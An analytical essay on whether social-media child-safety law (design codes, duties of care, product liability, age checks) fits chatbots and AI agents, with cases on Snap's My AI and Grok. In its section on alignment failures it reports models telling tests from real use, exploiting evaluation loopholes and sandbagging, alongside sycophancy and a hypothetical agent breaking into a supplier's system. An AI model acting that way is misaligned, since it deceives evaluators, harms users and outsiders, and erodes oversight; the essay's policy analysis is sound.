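# Whether legal tools built for social media can govern frontier AI systems

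## The four legal tools and the AI failures they are asked to reach

Over roughly the past decade, legislatures, regulators and courts have built a body of law for social media, most of it meant to protect children. Its four main tools are age-appropriate design codes, statutory duties of care, product-liability suits and age rules for app stores. Lawmakers and plaintiffs now apply the same tools to general AI models that hold conversations, write software and carry out tasks on their own. How well the tools fit depends on what they were made for and how these models fail, and some of these failures have no counterpart on Instagram or TikTok.

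### What each tool was built to fix

An age-appropriate design code requires online services that children are likely to use to assess the risks to them and set protective defaults. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote the first, which took effect in September 2020. In the foreword to the ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022), the commissioner Elizabeth Denham described services that gather data from the moment a child opens an app and may use it to keep the child there longer, shape what the child sees and tailor advertisements. The code requires services to collect as little data as they can and to keep location tracking and profiling off unless they can show a compelling reason to turn them on. *Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era* (Fazlullah, Grosshans and colleagues, 2026), written for Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that campaigned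 for such laws in the United States, lists California, Maryland, Nebraska and Vermont as the four states with laws largely modelled on the British code. The British code is a form of data protection law, so it covers only harms that arise from processing personal data.

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Manufacturers have owed one under negligence law for about a century. Statutes such as Britain's Online Safety Act extend the duty to platforms because no regulator can judge millions of posts one by one, so the law holds the platform responsible for the systems that spread them. American bills focus more on design features. The Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to take reasonable care in designing features that could harm minors. It passed the US Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but as Fazlullah and colleagues recount,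 the House never voted on it.

Product-liability suits target compulsive use. A plaintiff argues that the product has a design defect, a flaw that makes it unreasonably dangerous, and that the maker should pay for the injury. Plaintiffs focus on design partly to get around Section 230, the 1996 US statute that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. Endless feeds, autoplay and night-time notifications are the company's own work. Internal documents have also helped plaintiffs. According to Fazlullah and colleagues, Meta employees and executives used terms such as "digital cocaine" for their products. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* that juries have since returned verdicts against Meta and YouTube, and that Meta has agreed to an $18 billion settlement that includes changes to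 its platforms.

App-store rules apply earlier, when a child installs an unsuitable app. Most services have relied on whatever age a user types in. In a 2023 survey that Fazlullah and colleagues cite, 68% of children under 13 said they used social media or apps rated for teenagers, and almost 45% used apps rated 17+ or 18+. A California law passed in October 2025, with support from Google and Meta, has parents declare a child's age once and requires the app store or operating system to pass an age signal to each app.

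### How a frontier AI system differs from a feed

A frontier AI system is a product or agent built on one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The systems this covers change as the technology improves, which makes the definition awkward to use in a statute. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition, describing frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI. It also distinguishes models from systems. GPT-5 is a model, a trained program that turns inputs into outputs, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

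The most obvious difference between an AI system and a social media feed is that the AI system writes its own output, while the feed selects and ranks what other people have posted. When a chatbot gives a teenager bad advice, the company isn't just carrying another user's words, so laws built around "user content" have to be stretched or rewritten to apply.

A chatbot's behaviour is also learned, whereas much of a feed is coded feature by feature. An engineer wrote autoplay, for example, and can remove it. (The ranking behind a feed is learned too, but it only selects among existing posts.) A model's developer collects vast amounts of text and other data, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of the connections inside it, to reduce its mistakes. In a later stage, the developer rewards the answers that people prefer. If people tend to prefer answers that agree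 with them, this rewards agreement, whether or not anyone at the company intended it. Because no single line of code produces the flattery, the developer has to train the model further, add filters or change its instructions, and then test whether the changes worked.

It can also be hard to say what the product is, because one model can serve many products. Developers offer models through apps, websites and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let another company's software send requests to the model and use the replies. A shop's customer-service bot may run on a model from a developer that the customer has never heard of. A single developer can also sell one model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two products that are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open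 to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. A law that regulates "the service" may apply to one but not the other.

Finally, the system can act as an agent, meaning that it uses software tools to take actions over many steps with little human direction. ChatGPT Agent and the programming tool Claude Code are examples. Developers build agents by surrounding a model with additional software, often called scaffolding, that lets it plan and use other programs. Unlike a social media feed, which can influence what a person does next, an agent can itself log in to a third party's server and change files there.

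### Alignment failures, and what is not one

An alignment failure occurs when a model, because of what it learned, behaves differently from how its developer or user intended. Bengio and colleagues use "misalignment" for the underlying tendency and "malfunction" for any failure of a system to operate as intended. A server crash is therefore a malfunction but not an alignment failure.

Intention is the difficult part of this definition, especially for companion chatbots, which people use, or companies design, for a continuing personal or emotional relationship. Bernstein (2026) argues in *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, that many companies design these bots to flatter users and to act hurt when users try to leave, because time on the platform brings in money. If so, the bot behaves as its developer intended, but not as the user intended. The same flattery from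 a general-purpose assistant may be a by-product of training that the developer is trying to remove. The user probably can't tell the difference, but it could matter a good deal in litigation, because a plaintiff suing over a companion bot could show the jury a design decision.

Alignment failures fall into three groups, according to who is exposed and where.

The most familiar of these failures is harm to the user in conversation, which includes sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest), encouragement of dependence, and safeguards that weaken as a conversation goes on. The case that comes up most often is that of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. According to *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That* (Hinduja, 2026), his exchanges with ChatGPT began with homework and over months turned into confiding,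 and safeguards that held early in a session later failed. In a national study by Hinduja, a criminologist, and Justin Patchin, nearly half of the teenagers who used conversational chatbots reported at least one harmful experience. That figure needs some care because the experiences counted range from misinformation to the promotion of self-harm.

Harm to outsiders comes through an agent's actions. Suppose a company tells an agent to speed up a slow program, and the agent does so by breaking into a supplier's system. The company never asked for that. The supplier had no account and never agreed to any terms of service, and it may not even know that an AI system was involved.

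Failures inside the developer occur before any release. Companies test their models before sale and use them internally for research, programming and other work. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A model may also sandbag, which means performing below its real ability on a test. At this stage there may be no customer, no app and no injured person. This group sometimes overlaps with harm to outsiders. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), for example, covers both a security incident at another company and the safeguards on OpenAI's own internal evaluations.

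All three differ from misuse, in which the user has a harmful purpose and the model complies, as when someone asks for help with a cyberattack and gets it. The usual defences are refusals, filters and restricted access, like those that separate Fable from Mythos. Discussions of chatbot safety often conflate misuse and misalignment. Bernstein lists encouragement of violence among the harms of companion bots, but part of the evidence is a test in which eight of ten popular chatbots helped to plan an attack when asked. Such compliance is a serious failing, but it is a different problem from a bot talking a reluctant user into violence. A person in distress who asks about methods of suicide is not misusing the model in this sense, because the person at risk is the user, so the case belongs with harm in conversation.

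### Five questions for any of these laws

To find out whether a law reaches a given failure, a lawyer has to answer five questions.

1. Whom does the law cover? A rule for social media platforms may miss a chatbot entirely, and a rule for chatbot apps may miss the same model when a programmer reaches it through an API.
2. What triggers the duty? Depending on the law, it might be the likely presence of children, the processing of personal data, a foreseeable injury or an actual one. A trigger that needs a member of the public does nothing before release.
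3. What must the company do? "Turn off autoplay for minors" is an instruction that a company can carry out by Friday. "Do not foster emotional dependence" names a result, and the developer has to work out how to get there and how to tell whether it has.
4. How does anyone discover a breach and prove it? Anyone with an account can see an endless feed. A safeguard that fails two hundred messages into a private conversation is much harder to spot, and outsiders may need the company's records. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, recalls that social media companies did let researchers see internal data, but at their own discretion and only for as long as they liked.
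5. What is the remedy? It might be a fine, damages or an order to change the product. Damages need an injured person. An order to change a learned behaviour needs some way of checking that the behaviour has changed.

### The case for reusing the toolkit, and the reply

The public debate about reusing social media's legal tools for AI has mostly concerned children talking to chatbots. Bernstein makes the fullest case for reuse in *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media*, an earlier essay for After Babel, a newsletter on technology and childhood. She argues that AI companions share social media's business model of maximising the time users spend on the platform, and that regulators have only a short time to act before that model becomes entrenched. Academics called for privacy by design in social media for years, but by the time the public listened, the opposite norms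 were already established.

Bernstein proposes five measures borrowed from social media regulation. Legislators could impose a duty of care, or a duty of loyalty that forbids a bot to create emotional dependence. They could restrict addictive features, both old ones, such as notifications, and new ones, such as human-sounding voices and declarations of friendship. They could require risk assessments or outside audits, and plans for handling conversations about suicide. They could set a minimum age, as Australia has for social media, and give parents controls, though she thinks parental controls are weak alone because a child can talk to a bot without anyone else noticing. She wants the rules to cover any bot with a human-like design, including ChatGPT and Gemini as well as specialised companion apps.

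Two parts of Bernstein's argument look shaky. She expects weaker resistance to age limits because companions are "not yet a mainstream part of youth culture", yet she also cites a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had tried one and 52% were regular users. If the survey is right, the chance to set limits before companions became mainstream was already shrinking. She also sets aside free-speech and Section 230 objections, though she predicts that companies will raise them. Technology companies have used these objections to fight many of the social media laws she wants to copy, often successfully in the lower courts. By May 2026 she had moved towards drug-style regulation. In the Brookings brief, she argues for approval before sale and for recalls of companion bots already on the market.

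Hinduja, writing in Tech Policy Press, rejects the premise that AI is a repeat of social media, though he does not mention her essay. He argues that child safety policy has focused for thirty years on who is talking to the child, because the danger on a platform was another person, and that a general-purpose assistant has no person at the other end. He makes an exception for companion apps because they simulate a relationship, and he would give them their own category and the strictest rules.

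His main target is the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill that would bar minors from AI companions and make companies verify that users are adults. He objects that its definition of a companion would include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because one part covers any chatbot with a persistent identity. But the wording he quotes also requires the chatbot to present itself as "a sentient being, fictional character, or social entity" in a manner that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. An assistant that tells users it is software might well not be covered. Still, "social entity" is vague enough to worry a cautious company, so his complaint about the drafting has some force even if he overstates it.

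Hinduja uses the Raine case to show that the danger had little to do with the product's category and can arise in any assistant after a long enough conversation. That seems right, but it fits poorly with his proposal to define companions more narrowly and reserve the strongest duties for products that meet the definition. An assistant sold for homework could then escape the long-conversation safety tests he asks Congress to require. Bernstein's rule would probably cover such an assistant, because it applies to design features across all platforms.

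Hinduja and Bernstein agree more on remedies than their titles suggest. Hinduja wants protective settings on by default, an age signal from the phone, and independent audits with access for researchers. Versions of all three already exist in design codes, app-store laws and platform audits. He disagrees with Bernstein mainly over which products to cover and whether to keep minors out.

Ambrose (2026) makes a more basic objection in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. State legislators have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, and many of them reuse age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans, which she says were ineffective for social media. If she is right, those bills would have the same problem even if chatbots were just like social media feeds.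 Her list does not include design codes, and there is a stronger case that these have changed something. Fazlullah and colleagues credit the British code with nearly 100 changes that companies made to their platforms, though that count does not measure how much better off children are.

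## Age-appropriate design codes and companion-chatbot laws

Section 123 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* requires the Information Commissioner to prepare the British design code, or Children's Code, but the ICO cannot fine a company simply for departing from it. The ICO can fine a company for breaching data protection law itself, by up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company that ignores the code will find it harder to show that it handles children's data fairly, and both the ICO and the courts must take the code into account when they judge whether it does. Some of the code now has firmer legal backing. According to *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*, official guidance for businesses, the UK's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has itself required services that children are likely to use to consider "children's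 higher protection matters" in their design since February 2026.

### How the Children's Code works

The code covers online services that process personal data and that under-18s are likely to use, whether or not the company targets them. The ICO takes "likely" to mean more probable than not, and considers how much the service appeals to children and what the company does to keep them out. A company that expected no children and later finds a significant number using its service must either follow the code or tighten access. Parliament excluded counselling and other preventive services, but the code does cover general wellbeing apps.

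A covered company then carries out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written account of how it handles people's data, the risks to them and how it will address those risks. It must treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration in the design. It must also either establish users' ages with a certainty that fits the risk or give all users the protections meant for children.

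The default settings are high privacy, with profiling off. If a company profiles children to choose what to show them, it has to make sure that the content isn't harmful. The ICO explains that data protection law makes the company responsible for what it serves to a child based on that child's data, though not for what third parties post.

The standard on nudging bars only designs that push children to hand over unnecessary data or weaken their privacy settings, such as a large green "yes" beside a small-print "no". It does not cover designs that just keep a child online for longer. The ICO deals with those under profiling, where its list of potentially harmful practices includes "timed notifications that respond to inactivity".

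### A general-purpose assistant under the code

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would almost certainly meet the coverage test. *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, from the American advocacy group Public Knowledge, cites a Common Sense Media finding that 70% of teenagers had used generative AI, and British teenagers are unlikely to be very different. The same model would probably fall outside the code when a firm's programmers use it through an API, because children are unlikely to use it that way. If a children's product runs on another company's model, the code's guidance on connected toys suggests that the product's maker is responsible for compliance. Under that guidance, a toymaker that buys in the online part of a talking teddy bear must still make sure that the whole toy complies.

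The impact assessment carries over well to chatbots, at least in principle. The code's restriction to harms from data processing matters less than it would for a feed, because a conversation with a chatbot is itself personal data. The rules on default settings carry over too, but they would apply to whether the assistant remembers earlier conversations and whether the developer uses them for training or advertising. A memory that builds up a picture of a child and shapes later answers looks much like profiling, so a developer would need a compelling reason to leave it on by default. The developer also could not attribute a harmful answer to a third party.

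The fit gets worse where a standard assumes a fixed set of features. An inspector can check the settings page to see whether location tracking is off, but there is no such setting for flattery. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (Tech Policy Press, 2025), by researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), explains that a platform has a library of material that someone can classify in advance, whereas a chatbot has no content until a user types something, and its answers vary. The article discusses laws that apply once a third of a site is pornographic, but the point also holds for design codes. An impact assessment describes a product on a certain date. If the developer retrains the model a month later, its behaviour can change even if every setting stays the same.

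The UK government's *Explanatory memorandum to the Age Appropriate Design Code 2020* (2020) describes the standards as technology-neutral design principles, so the ICO could in principle apply them to learned behaviour, though some would have to be interpreted more broadly. The nudging standard covers designs that lead children to give up data or weaken their privacy settings, so it does not cover a bot that pleads with a child not to log off. The ICO's warning against exploiting "human affirmation needs" has the same limit. The standard on detrimental use is a better fit because it bars uses of children's data that have been shown to harm their wellbeing, but the evidence of harm from chatbots is still at an early stage.

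A little-noticed standard, which requires a service to uphold its own published policies, might be more useful. If a developer publishes rules on how its model treats teenagers and the model breaks them in conversation, the ICO could argue that the developer has failed to meet the code. The alignment failure would then itself count as a breach, though the ICO would still need to obtain the conversations.

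### What the ICO did about Snap's My AI

The case against Snap shows how the process works. In February 2023 Snap added a chatbot called My AI to Snapchat, first for paying subscribers and from 19 April for all UK users. The chatbot used OpenAI's technology through an API, and Snap intended it to act as an "AI best friend". According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), about 35.5% of My AI's daily UK users before the general launch were aged 13 to 17. The figure for Snapchat as a whole was about 14.5% a year later.

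Snap completed an impact assessment three days before the first launch and had produced three more versions by the end of May. In October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice. It provisionally concluded that all four versions were inadequate and proposed to make Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until Snap had completed an adequate assessment.

The gaps were fairly basic. Snap had not explained how the bot used personal data for advertising, or considered whether people might tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search box. It rated risks in single words without giving reasons. It recorded that the dangers were "compounded" for teenagers, yet the first two versions contained no extra measures for them. All four versions rated the remaining risk to teenagers as "high" and accepted it, which should have obliged Snap to consult the ICO before going ahead.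 Snap replied that it had recorded "high" by mistake and meant "medium". The ICO accepted this after receiving a signed witness statement, but noted that the error had appeared in all four versions despite a process that Snap described as rigorous.

The fifth assessment, in November 2023, was far more thorough. Snap set out seven risks, estimated the likelihood and severity of each, explained which alternative safeguards it had rejected, and went through all 15 of the code's standards for teenage users. The risks included harmful or misleading answers, and teenagers relying on the bot for emotional support and becoming isolated. These go well beyond privacy as most people understand it, but the ICO can consider them because it reads the "rights and freedoms" that an assessment must protect as human rights in general.

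Snap also described measures for teenagers. It sends OpenAI an "age bucket", based on the lower of the user's stated age and the age Snap infers, and an instruction to give under-18s age-appropriate answers on subjects such as alcohol. In a notice, Snap tells teenagers to speak to an adult if they are unsure about an answer. Parents can see whether their child is using My AI and, after a later change, can turn it off. Snap also made the bot less useful for homework.

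In May 2024 the ICO concluded that it had no grounds for an enforcement notice. It imposed no fine, and its decision contains no final finding on whether the earlier assessments broke the law. The law requires an assessment before processing begins, but the adequate assessment arrived almost nine months after launch. In a statement closing the case, the ICO (2024) called its investigation "a warning shot for industry".

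The ICO judged the assessment and declined to endorse Snap's conclusions, including the rather surprising one that people would be "more tentative" with My AI than with older search-style services. The published decision reports no test of whether the bot behaved differently after receiving the signal that a user was under 18, because the legal provisions at issue concern assessment and consultation. The ICO had only Snap's account of its safeguards to show whether the model followed its instructions.

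### What the American codes copy and change

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act closely follows the British structure. It covers services "likely to be accessed by children" and would require impact assessments before launch, high-privacy defaults, and limits on profiling and on dark patterns (interfaces that manipulate people's choices). Companies may estimate users' ages or give everyone the children's protections. The Act's main change is to turn standards that the ICO presents as flexible into direct statutory duties.

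That made them easier to attack in court. After a federal appeals ruling in March 2026, California still cannot enforce the impact assessments, the limits on data use or the ban on dark patterns, according to the law firm Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026). It may enforce age estimation, protective defaults, privacy notices that a child can read, and signals that alert children when someone is tracking them. Loeb & Loeb's *Children’s Online Privacy in 2026* (2026) lists the data-use rules among those the state may enforce, but Cooley goes through the opinion provision by provision, and Holland & Knight (2026) agree with Cooley. Holland & Knight add that the state agreed to pause enforcement during an earlier round of the case and might do so again.

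Risk assessment, limits on profiling and rules against manipulation are the parts of the design codes that carry over best to chatbots, but the courts have blocked them. The remaining duties mostly concern settings and notices.

Codes in other states have fared better so far. As of June 2026, no court had blocked the Maryland or South Carolina codes, although both faced challenges. The table is based on Loeb & Loeb's survey from that month.

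| State | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Since October 2024 | Limits on collecting, selling and sharing children's data; ban on dark patterns |
| Nebraska | Since January 2026 | Limits on data use; protective defaults; ban on dark patterns; impact assessments under the state's general privacy law |
| South Carolina | Since February 2026 | Reasonable care in data use and design features; protective defaults; no impact assessment |
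| Vermont | From January 2027 | Duty to prevent foreseeable emotional distress, compulsive use and discrimination; protective defaults; ban on profiling |

Nebraska's code originally applied only to companies that made at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data, so it would not have covered an assistant funded by subscriptions. An amendment in July 2026 removed that condition. Vermont's test for coverage is much wider than Britain's, since it appears to include a service even if as little as 2% of its audience is under 18.

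Vermont's code also moves furthest from data protection. A developer whose assistant made teenagers compulsive users could breach it without misusing any data. It therefore covers harm in conversation better than the other codes do, although a developer could dispute whether harm was "foreseeable" when the model's behaviour had surprised the developer too.

### Laws written for companion chatbots

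State legislators have also started to regulate chatbot conversations, beginning with New York in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes New York's transparency and safety rules as similar to those in SB 243, which California enacted that October, but says California's law was the first to include protections specifically for young people. Both states require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service.

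California's law applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available in the state, which can include a company that runs its bot on another developer's model. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), an analysis prepared for the final debates, explains that operators must disclose that the bot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must make this disclosure regardless, suggest a break every three hours and keep the bot from engaging in sexual conduct. Most of these duties began in January 2026. Bass, Berry & Sims' *California Companion Chatbot Bill* says operators must also report annually from July 2027.

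The reports will go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention and include the number of crisis referrals. A referral shows that the safeguard was triggered, though not necessarily that it worked, and the count omits cases where a model missed the warning signs. A low number could therefore mean that few users were in danger or that the system was bad at detecting them.

Washington and Oregon passed laws in March 2026 that take effect in January 2027. According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), both laws require disclosure, crisis protocols and safeguards for minors, and both let individuals sue, with damages of $1,000 per violation in Oregon. In Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026), a business-liability group argues that lawsuits would leave well-meaning companies unsure of the rules, and that regulators should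 define them. Washington's governor signed the bill unchanged. One argument for allowing lawsuits is that a family with the chat log may know about a failed safeguard long before any regulator does.

Whether these laws cover a general-purpose assistant depends on a few words in each. California's law covers a system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The test is what the system can do, so it matters little that a developer sells it for research or homework. ChatGPT can plausibly do all of this, and VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that the definition could cover ordinary assistants. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025)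 notes exclusions for bots used solely for purposes such as customer service, but these are little help to a general-purpose assistant, which has many other uses.

Washington's definition is close to California's, but Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) lists "general virtual assistants" among the exclusions. Read literally, this might mean ChatGPT is exempt in Washington but covered in California. That reading is open to doubt, because an assistant that keeps up a relationship over months of conversation fits the main definition. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from a privacy professionals' association, treats Washington's bill as a prime example of the new chatbot laws, whose definitions are often broad. It also notes that people often use services such as ChatGPT as companions.

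The federal GUARD Act would go further. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, and a Senate committee approved it unanimously in April 2026. It would bar minors from companion chatbots, require age checks, and make chatbots disclose regularly that they are not human, and it carries criminal penalties. Public Knowledge quotes language covering any chatbot that "produces expressive content or responses not fully predetermined by the developer", which includes ChatGPT, and concludes that the bill would bar under-18s from all of them. But that language seems to define chatbots in general, while the ban applies to companions, which the bill defines more narrowly in the wording that Hinduja quotes. An assistant would probably have to make the disclosures even if the ban did not cover it.

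At least one bill in Congress draws finer distinctions. Ambrose complains that the original CHAT Act, another Senate proposal, would have treated even Siri as a companion, and she welcomes a revised version from July 2026 that sorts chatbots into tiers. Tiers would spare a shop's recommendation bot from rules about emotional dependence, but they help less with an assistant that someone uses for algebra and then confides in later that evening.

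### Checking ages and changing the model's answers

Ambrose mainly objects to laws that make every user prove their age, because asking for identity documents is intrusive and some adults don't have them. She also argues that bans deprive teenagers of useful support and that children get around them anyway. These are good objections to the GUARD Act, but they are weaker against the design codes in Britain and California, which let a company skip age checks if it gives all its users the children's protections.

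Few developers of general assistants are likely to want that, so they need some form of age assurance, which means establishing or estimating a user's age. Ambrose describes the system OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT in 2026, which uses signals such as how long an account has existed and when its owner is active. It moves anyone it takes for a minor into an "under-18 experience" with more filters. An adult mistaken for a minor can leave it by taking a selfie for a face scan. She cites a success rate of 99.3% on 13- to 17-year-olds for Yoti, a large age-estimation service, but that figure doesn't measure how often the software mistakes adults for children. Guessing age from behaviour is also a kind of profiling. The British code requires profiling to be off by default unless there is a compelling reason for it, and protecting children would probably qualify.

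Once a developer has a user's age, it must decide how to use it. The CSMaP researchers consider three possibilities in Tech Policy Press. A developer could build a separate product for minors, which would be clear, but teenagers who found it inferior might go elsewhere. It could filter a single product by age, though no filter on such variable output will be perfect. Or regulators could require testing, transparency reports and evidence that the developer is reducing foreseeable harm, roughly as the design codes do. The researchers think this last approach might suit chatbots better but find it underspecified and hard to enforce. The Snap case supports their concern about enforcement, since even a detailed assessment did not cover the bot's actual behaviour.

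Character.AI, a companion service, gave under-18s a separate, more restrictive model, an approach that Public Knowledge praises as better than a ban. The company later announced that it would end open-ended conversations for minors from November 2025. This suggests that Character.AI did not trust the separate model enough to rely on it. It doesn't prove that the model was unsafe, because the company was also facing a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

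Snap and OpenAI chose to filter. An age signal mostly changes the instructions and filters around a model that was trained on everyone's data. If the model tends to flatter people, or if its safeguards weaken over a long conversation, knowing that the user is fifteen does not fix either problem. The developer would have to test the under-18 version separately, in long conversations, to find out whether it behaves any better.

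The CSMaP researchers also worry about where teenagers would go. After American states introduced age checks for pornography, some users hid their location and others moved to sites that ignored the law. With chatbots, teenagers might turn to foreign services or to models that run on their own computers with few safeguards. The comparison with pornography seems stronger for companions than for assistants, because a teenager who wants help with an essay has less reason to look for a way around the checks.

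Ambrose would also leave sycophancy out of legislation, arguing that the term is vague and that users like sycophancy. Vagueness is a problem for a statute, but her second point is weaker. The study she cites found that people preferred sycophantic models even when the advice was bad, which is a reason not to leave the matter to user preference. She adds that only 9% of answers were sycophantic in Anthropic's research, but at that rate a teenager who received a hundred answers in an evening would get about nine sycophantic ones.

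### Adults remain outside

Public Knowledge instead objects that the GUARD Act would let companies carry on much as before as long as they kept children out. Most of the people whose deaths led to the first lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT were adults, so even a perfect age check would have sent them to the adult version.

Age assurance may even leave adults with less protection. OpenAI made ChatGPT more restrictive after Adam Raine's death. According to Public Knowledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that the company could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" and would allow adults to have erotic conversations behind an age gate. Some of this is a reasonable way to treat adults, but a person in crisis at 25 can be just as vulnerable to a flattering model as one at 17, and the developer can't identify those adults from an age signal.

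The companion-chatbot laws protect adults somewhat better than the design codes do. In California, the crisis protocol and the rule against letting people mistake a bot for a human cover users of any age. The three-hour break reminders and the protection from sexual conduct cover only users the operator knows are minors.

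## Duty-of-care statutes in Britain, Europe, Australia and the United States

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces, protects both children and adults, though it protects adults mainly from illegal content. Parliament wrote the Act with social media and search engines in mind, and ministers and lawyers have spent much of 2026 working out how far it applies to chatbots. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that two thirds of adults use chatbots too, and that both adults and children turn to them for companionship.

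### How the Online Safety Act works

A company must first determine whether its service falls into one of the Act's categories. A user-to-user service lets users encounter what other users generate, upload or share. A search service lets people search more than one website or database. The Act also covers services that publish pornography, whose main duty is to keep children out with effective age checks. These categories cover far more than the big platforms. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, a post on his internet law blog, Smith (2026) cites a government estimate of 100,000 providers worldwide. The government expected about 80% of the 25,000 British providers to have fewer than ten employees.

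The company then assesses its risks. A user-to-user service must consider how likely its users are to come across illegal content, taking into account its algorithms and how easily, quickly and widely content can spread. If children are likely to use the service, the company must also assess the risk from content that is legal but harmful to them.

Next, the company has to act on what it found by putting "proportionate systems and processes in place", as Murray (2026) puts it in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, a ministerial statement to Parliament. A company can adopt the measures Ofcom recommends in its codes of practice or choose others that meet the duty equally well, as Griffiths (2026) reminded providers on Ofcom's behalf in *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance*. The codes are quite specific. The changes that Murray put before Parliament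 in November recommend hash matching, which compares content with a database of known illegal images, and software that looks for previously unidentified child abuse images.

Ofcom can fine a company that fails in these duties up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. To prove a breach, Ofcom has to show that the assessment or the safety systems were inadequate, not just that one illegal post appeared. The ICO took a similar approach when it examined Snap's paperwork under the Children's Code.

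It isn't yet clear that this process works even for social media. At a House of Lords hearing in November, recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), the chair cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties took effect. That is early, and in a House of Commons Library briefing, also titled *The Online Safety Act*, Woodhouse (2026) expects full implementation only by mid-2027. Still, proposals to extend the Act to chatbots rely on a method with little track record.

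### Two assistants under Ofcom's three conditions

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) states that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it lets people interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers, and cannot generate pornographic content. A chatbot that fails any one of these conditions comes under at least some of the Act's rules.

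An assistant meets all three conditions if it answers only from what it learned in training, gives users no way to share its replies and cannot produce pornography. Its developer then has no duties under the Act, regardless of what the model outputs. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, compares Replika, a companion app where each user talks to an AI partner in private, to a game in which players never meet one another.

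When the same assistant has web search, it finds web documents that match the user's question, adds them to the model's input and has the model write an answer based on them (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, 2025). It therefore fails the second condition, and Ofcom treats it as a search service. ChatGPT and Claude have both offered web search for some time, so the Act already covers the best-known assistants to some extent.

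It is unclear how much of what a chatbot writes after searching the web falls under the Online Safety Act's duties for search services. Those duties concern content that users may encounter in search results, which the Act defines as content presented in response to a user's search request. In *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, an analysis for the CREATe research centre, law lecturer Rei-Anderson (2026) argues that this covers at most the material the chatbot finds. It may not cover even that, because the chatbot does the searching and the user only asked a question. Taylor Wessing reads the definition more generously, noting that it isn't limited to copies of other people's content, so a summary could count. The firm also doubts whether a developer that relies on somebody else's search engine is a search provider.

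Even on the generous reading, the duties would seem to apply to only some of the assistant's replies in a conversation. If a user asks for a clinic's opening hours, the assistant searches, and its answer is arguably a search result. If she then says she feels hopeless, the assistant may reply without searching, and that reply is hard to classify as a search result.

Sharing features raise a similar problem. An assistant becomes a user-to-user service if it offers group chats or a library of characters that users build for each other. In a 2024 open letter, Ofcom went further and treated everything these user-made bots write as user-generated content. Rei-Anderson doubts this, because regulated content must be something another user may encounter, and nobody else encounters a private chat with a bot. If Rei-Anderson is right, the Act could apply to a character service without covering its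 riskiest conversations.

### The Grok case

xAI's chatbot Grok is available as a separate service and through an account on the social network X. Around the start of 2026, people were using the account to create and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. According to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026), Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risk of people in Britain seeing illegal content, and whether it updated that assessment before making significant changes to the service. On 15 January, X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026).

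On 3 February Ofcom (2026) said that it could investigate X, but not xAI over illegal images created with the standalone Grok service. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, by the law firm CMS, explains that xAI's version had no user-to-user or search element. Whether a request to the same chatbot could lead to an Ofcom investigation therefore depended on where the user typed it. Even the case against X concerns circulation. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) describes it as a test of whether X assessed and reduced the risk of deepfakes spreading on the network.

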